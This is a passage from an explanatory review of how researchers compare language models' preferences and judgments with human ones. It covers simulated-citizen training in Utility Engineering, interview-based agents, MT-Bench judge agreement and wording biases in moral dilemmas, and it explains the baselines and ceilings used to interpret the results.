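If the citizens were nearly unanimous, the untrained model was far worse than another citizen at matching the majority, and even the trained model missed many clear preferences. If they split 70 to 30, the untrained model already did better than another citizen, and the trained model was almost perfect. Real questions would vary more than this, but the vote shares would show which case is closer to the truth. Mazeika and colleagues trained on those shares, so they could calculate the citizens' agreement without querying the model again. Six votes can also tie, and they don't explain how they counted those questions.

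Even without a baseline, the rise of 17.4 points shows that training moved the model's choices towards the target. With 2,550 test questions, chance can't explain a change of that size. But the test is easier than it may appear, because each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average and the test questions were mostly new pairings of these familiar outcomes. A model could do well by learning a single score for each of the 373 outcomes.

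The target was Llama-3.3-70B's predictions of how various Americans would vote, so the result does not show that the model moved towards Americans' actual preferences. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that language models stood in for human participants and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The life-story results show that a profile can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. The average of many simulated citizens might still be close to public opinion even if each one is inaccurate, but establishing that would require votes from real people.

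A researcher could check this by asking a representative panel a few hundred of the test questions and measuring the panel's agreement with Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. If agreement with the simulated majority rose by 17 points but agreement with real people rose by only three, the training would mostly have taught the small model the larger model's assumptions.

### Scoring against a person's own consistency

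Park, Zou and colleagues tried a more detailed way to simulate individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

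Simulations based on interviews matched people's answers 68.85% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The main result was the ratio of the two, about 0.85. That ratio was about 0.71 for simulations based only on demographic details, so the interviews helped considerably.

Dividing agreement by test-retest consistency allows for people changing their minds, but the ratio is easy to misread. On the life stories, GPT-5.4's immediate answers would score 89% (66.3 / 74.5), compared with 82% for another person and 67% for a coin toss. Under the life-story paper's assumptions, someone who knew each person's settled preference would score 114%, so 100% is not the maximum. The ratio is more informative when a study also reports it for another person and for random answers.

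Abdel Haq and colleagues later tried to personalise GPT-5.4 using eight attitude questions, which helped much less than Park and colleagues' interviews. This may be because a two-hour interview contains far more information. The survey answers that Park and colleagues predicted may also be easier to infer from an interview than choices between life stories. Someone's account of their life often reveals their politics or religion, but it may not reveal whether they would rather be a long-lived accountant or a short-lived musician. Giving the model full interviews before it chooses between life stories would separate these explanations.

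### Chatbot replies and moral dilemmas

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, helped make it common to compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two replies. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts.

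With a baseline of 81%, the majority ceiling can be at most about 89%. For an average baseline B, the maximum is (1 + √(2B − 1))/2, which is reached when people are divided in the same proportion on every pair. GPT-4's score lies between 81% and 89%, as one would expect from a consistent judge that usually sides with the majority.

Later work on judging replies has made this comparison stricter. Lyu and colleagues scored people and automatic judges against the same panels, Elangovan and colleagues separated clear items from contested ones, and the alternative annotator test replaced a simple comparison of percentages with a statistical test. Most comparisons of preferences between outcomes do not yet use all three practices.

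Moral dilemmas are closer to the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, and with them the wording of the question can create a difference between models and people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. The models were also more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

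A follow-up experiment found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", while people did not. A model could therefore give opposite advice about the same dilemma depending on whether it was asked about acting or refraining. In a study that used only one of these wordings, this tendency would look like a moral disagreement with people. Researchers could remove much of the effect by asking each question both ways and averaging the answers, as they do with the order of two outcomes.
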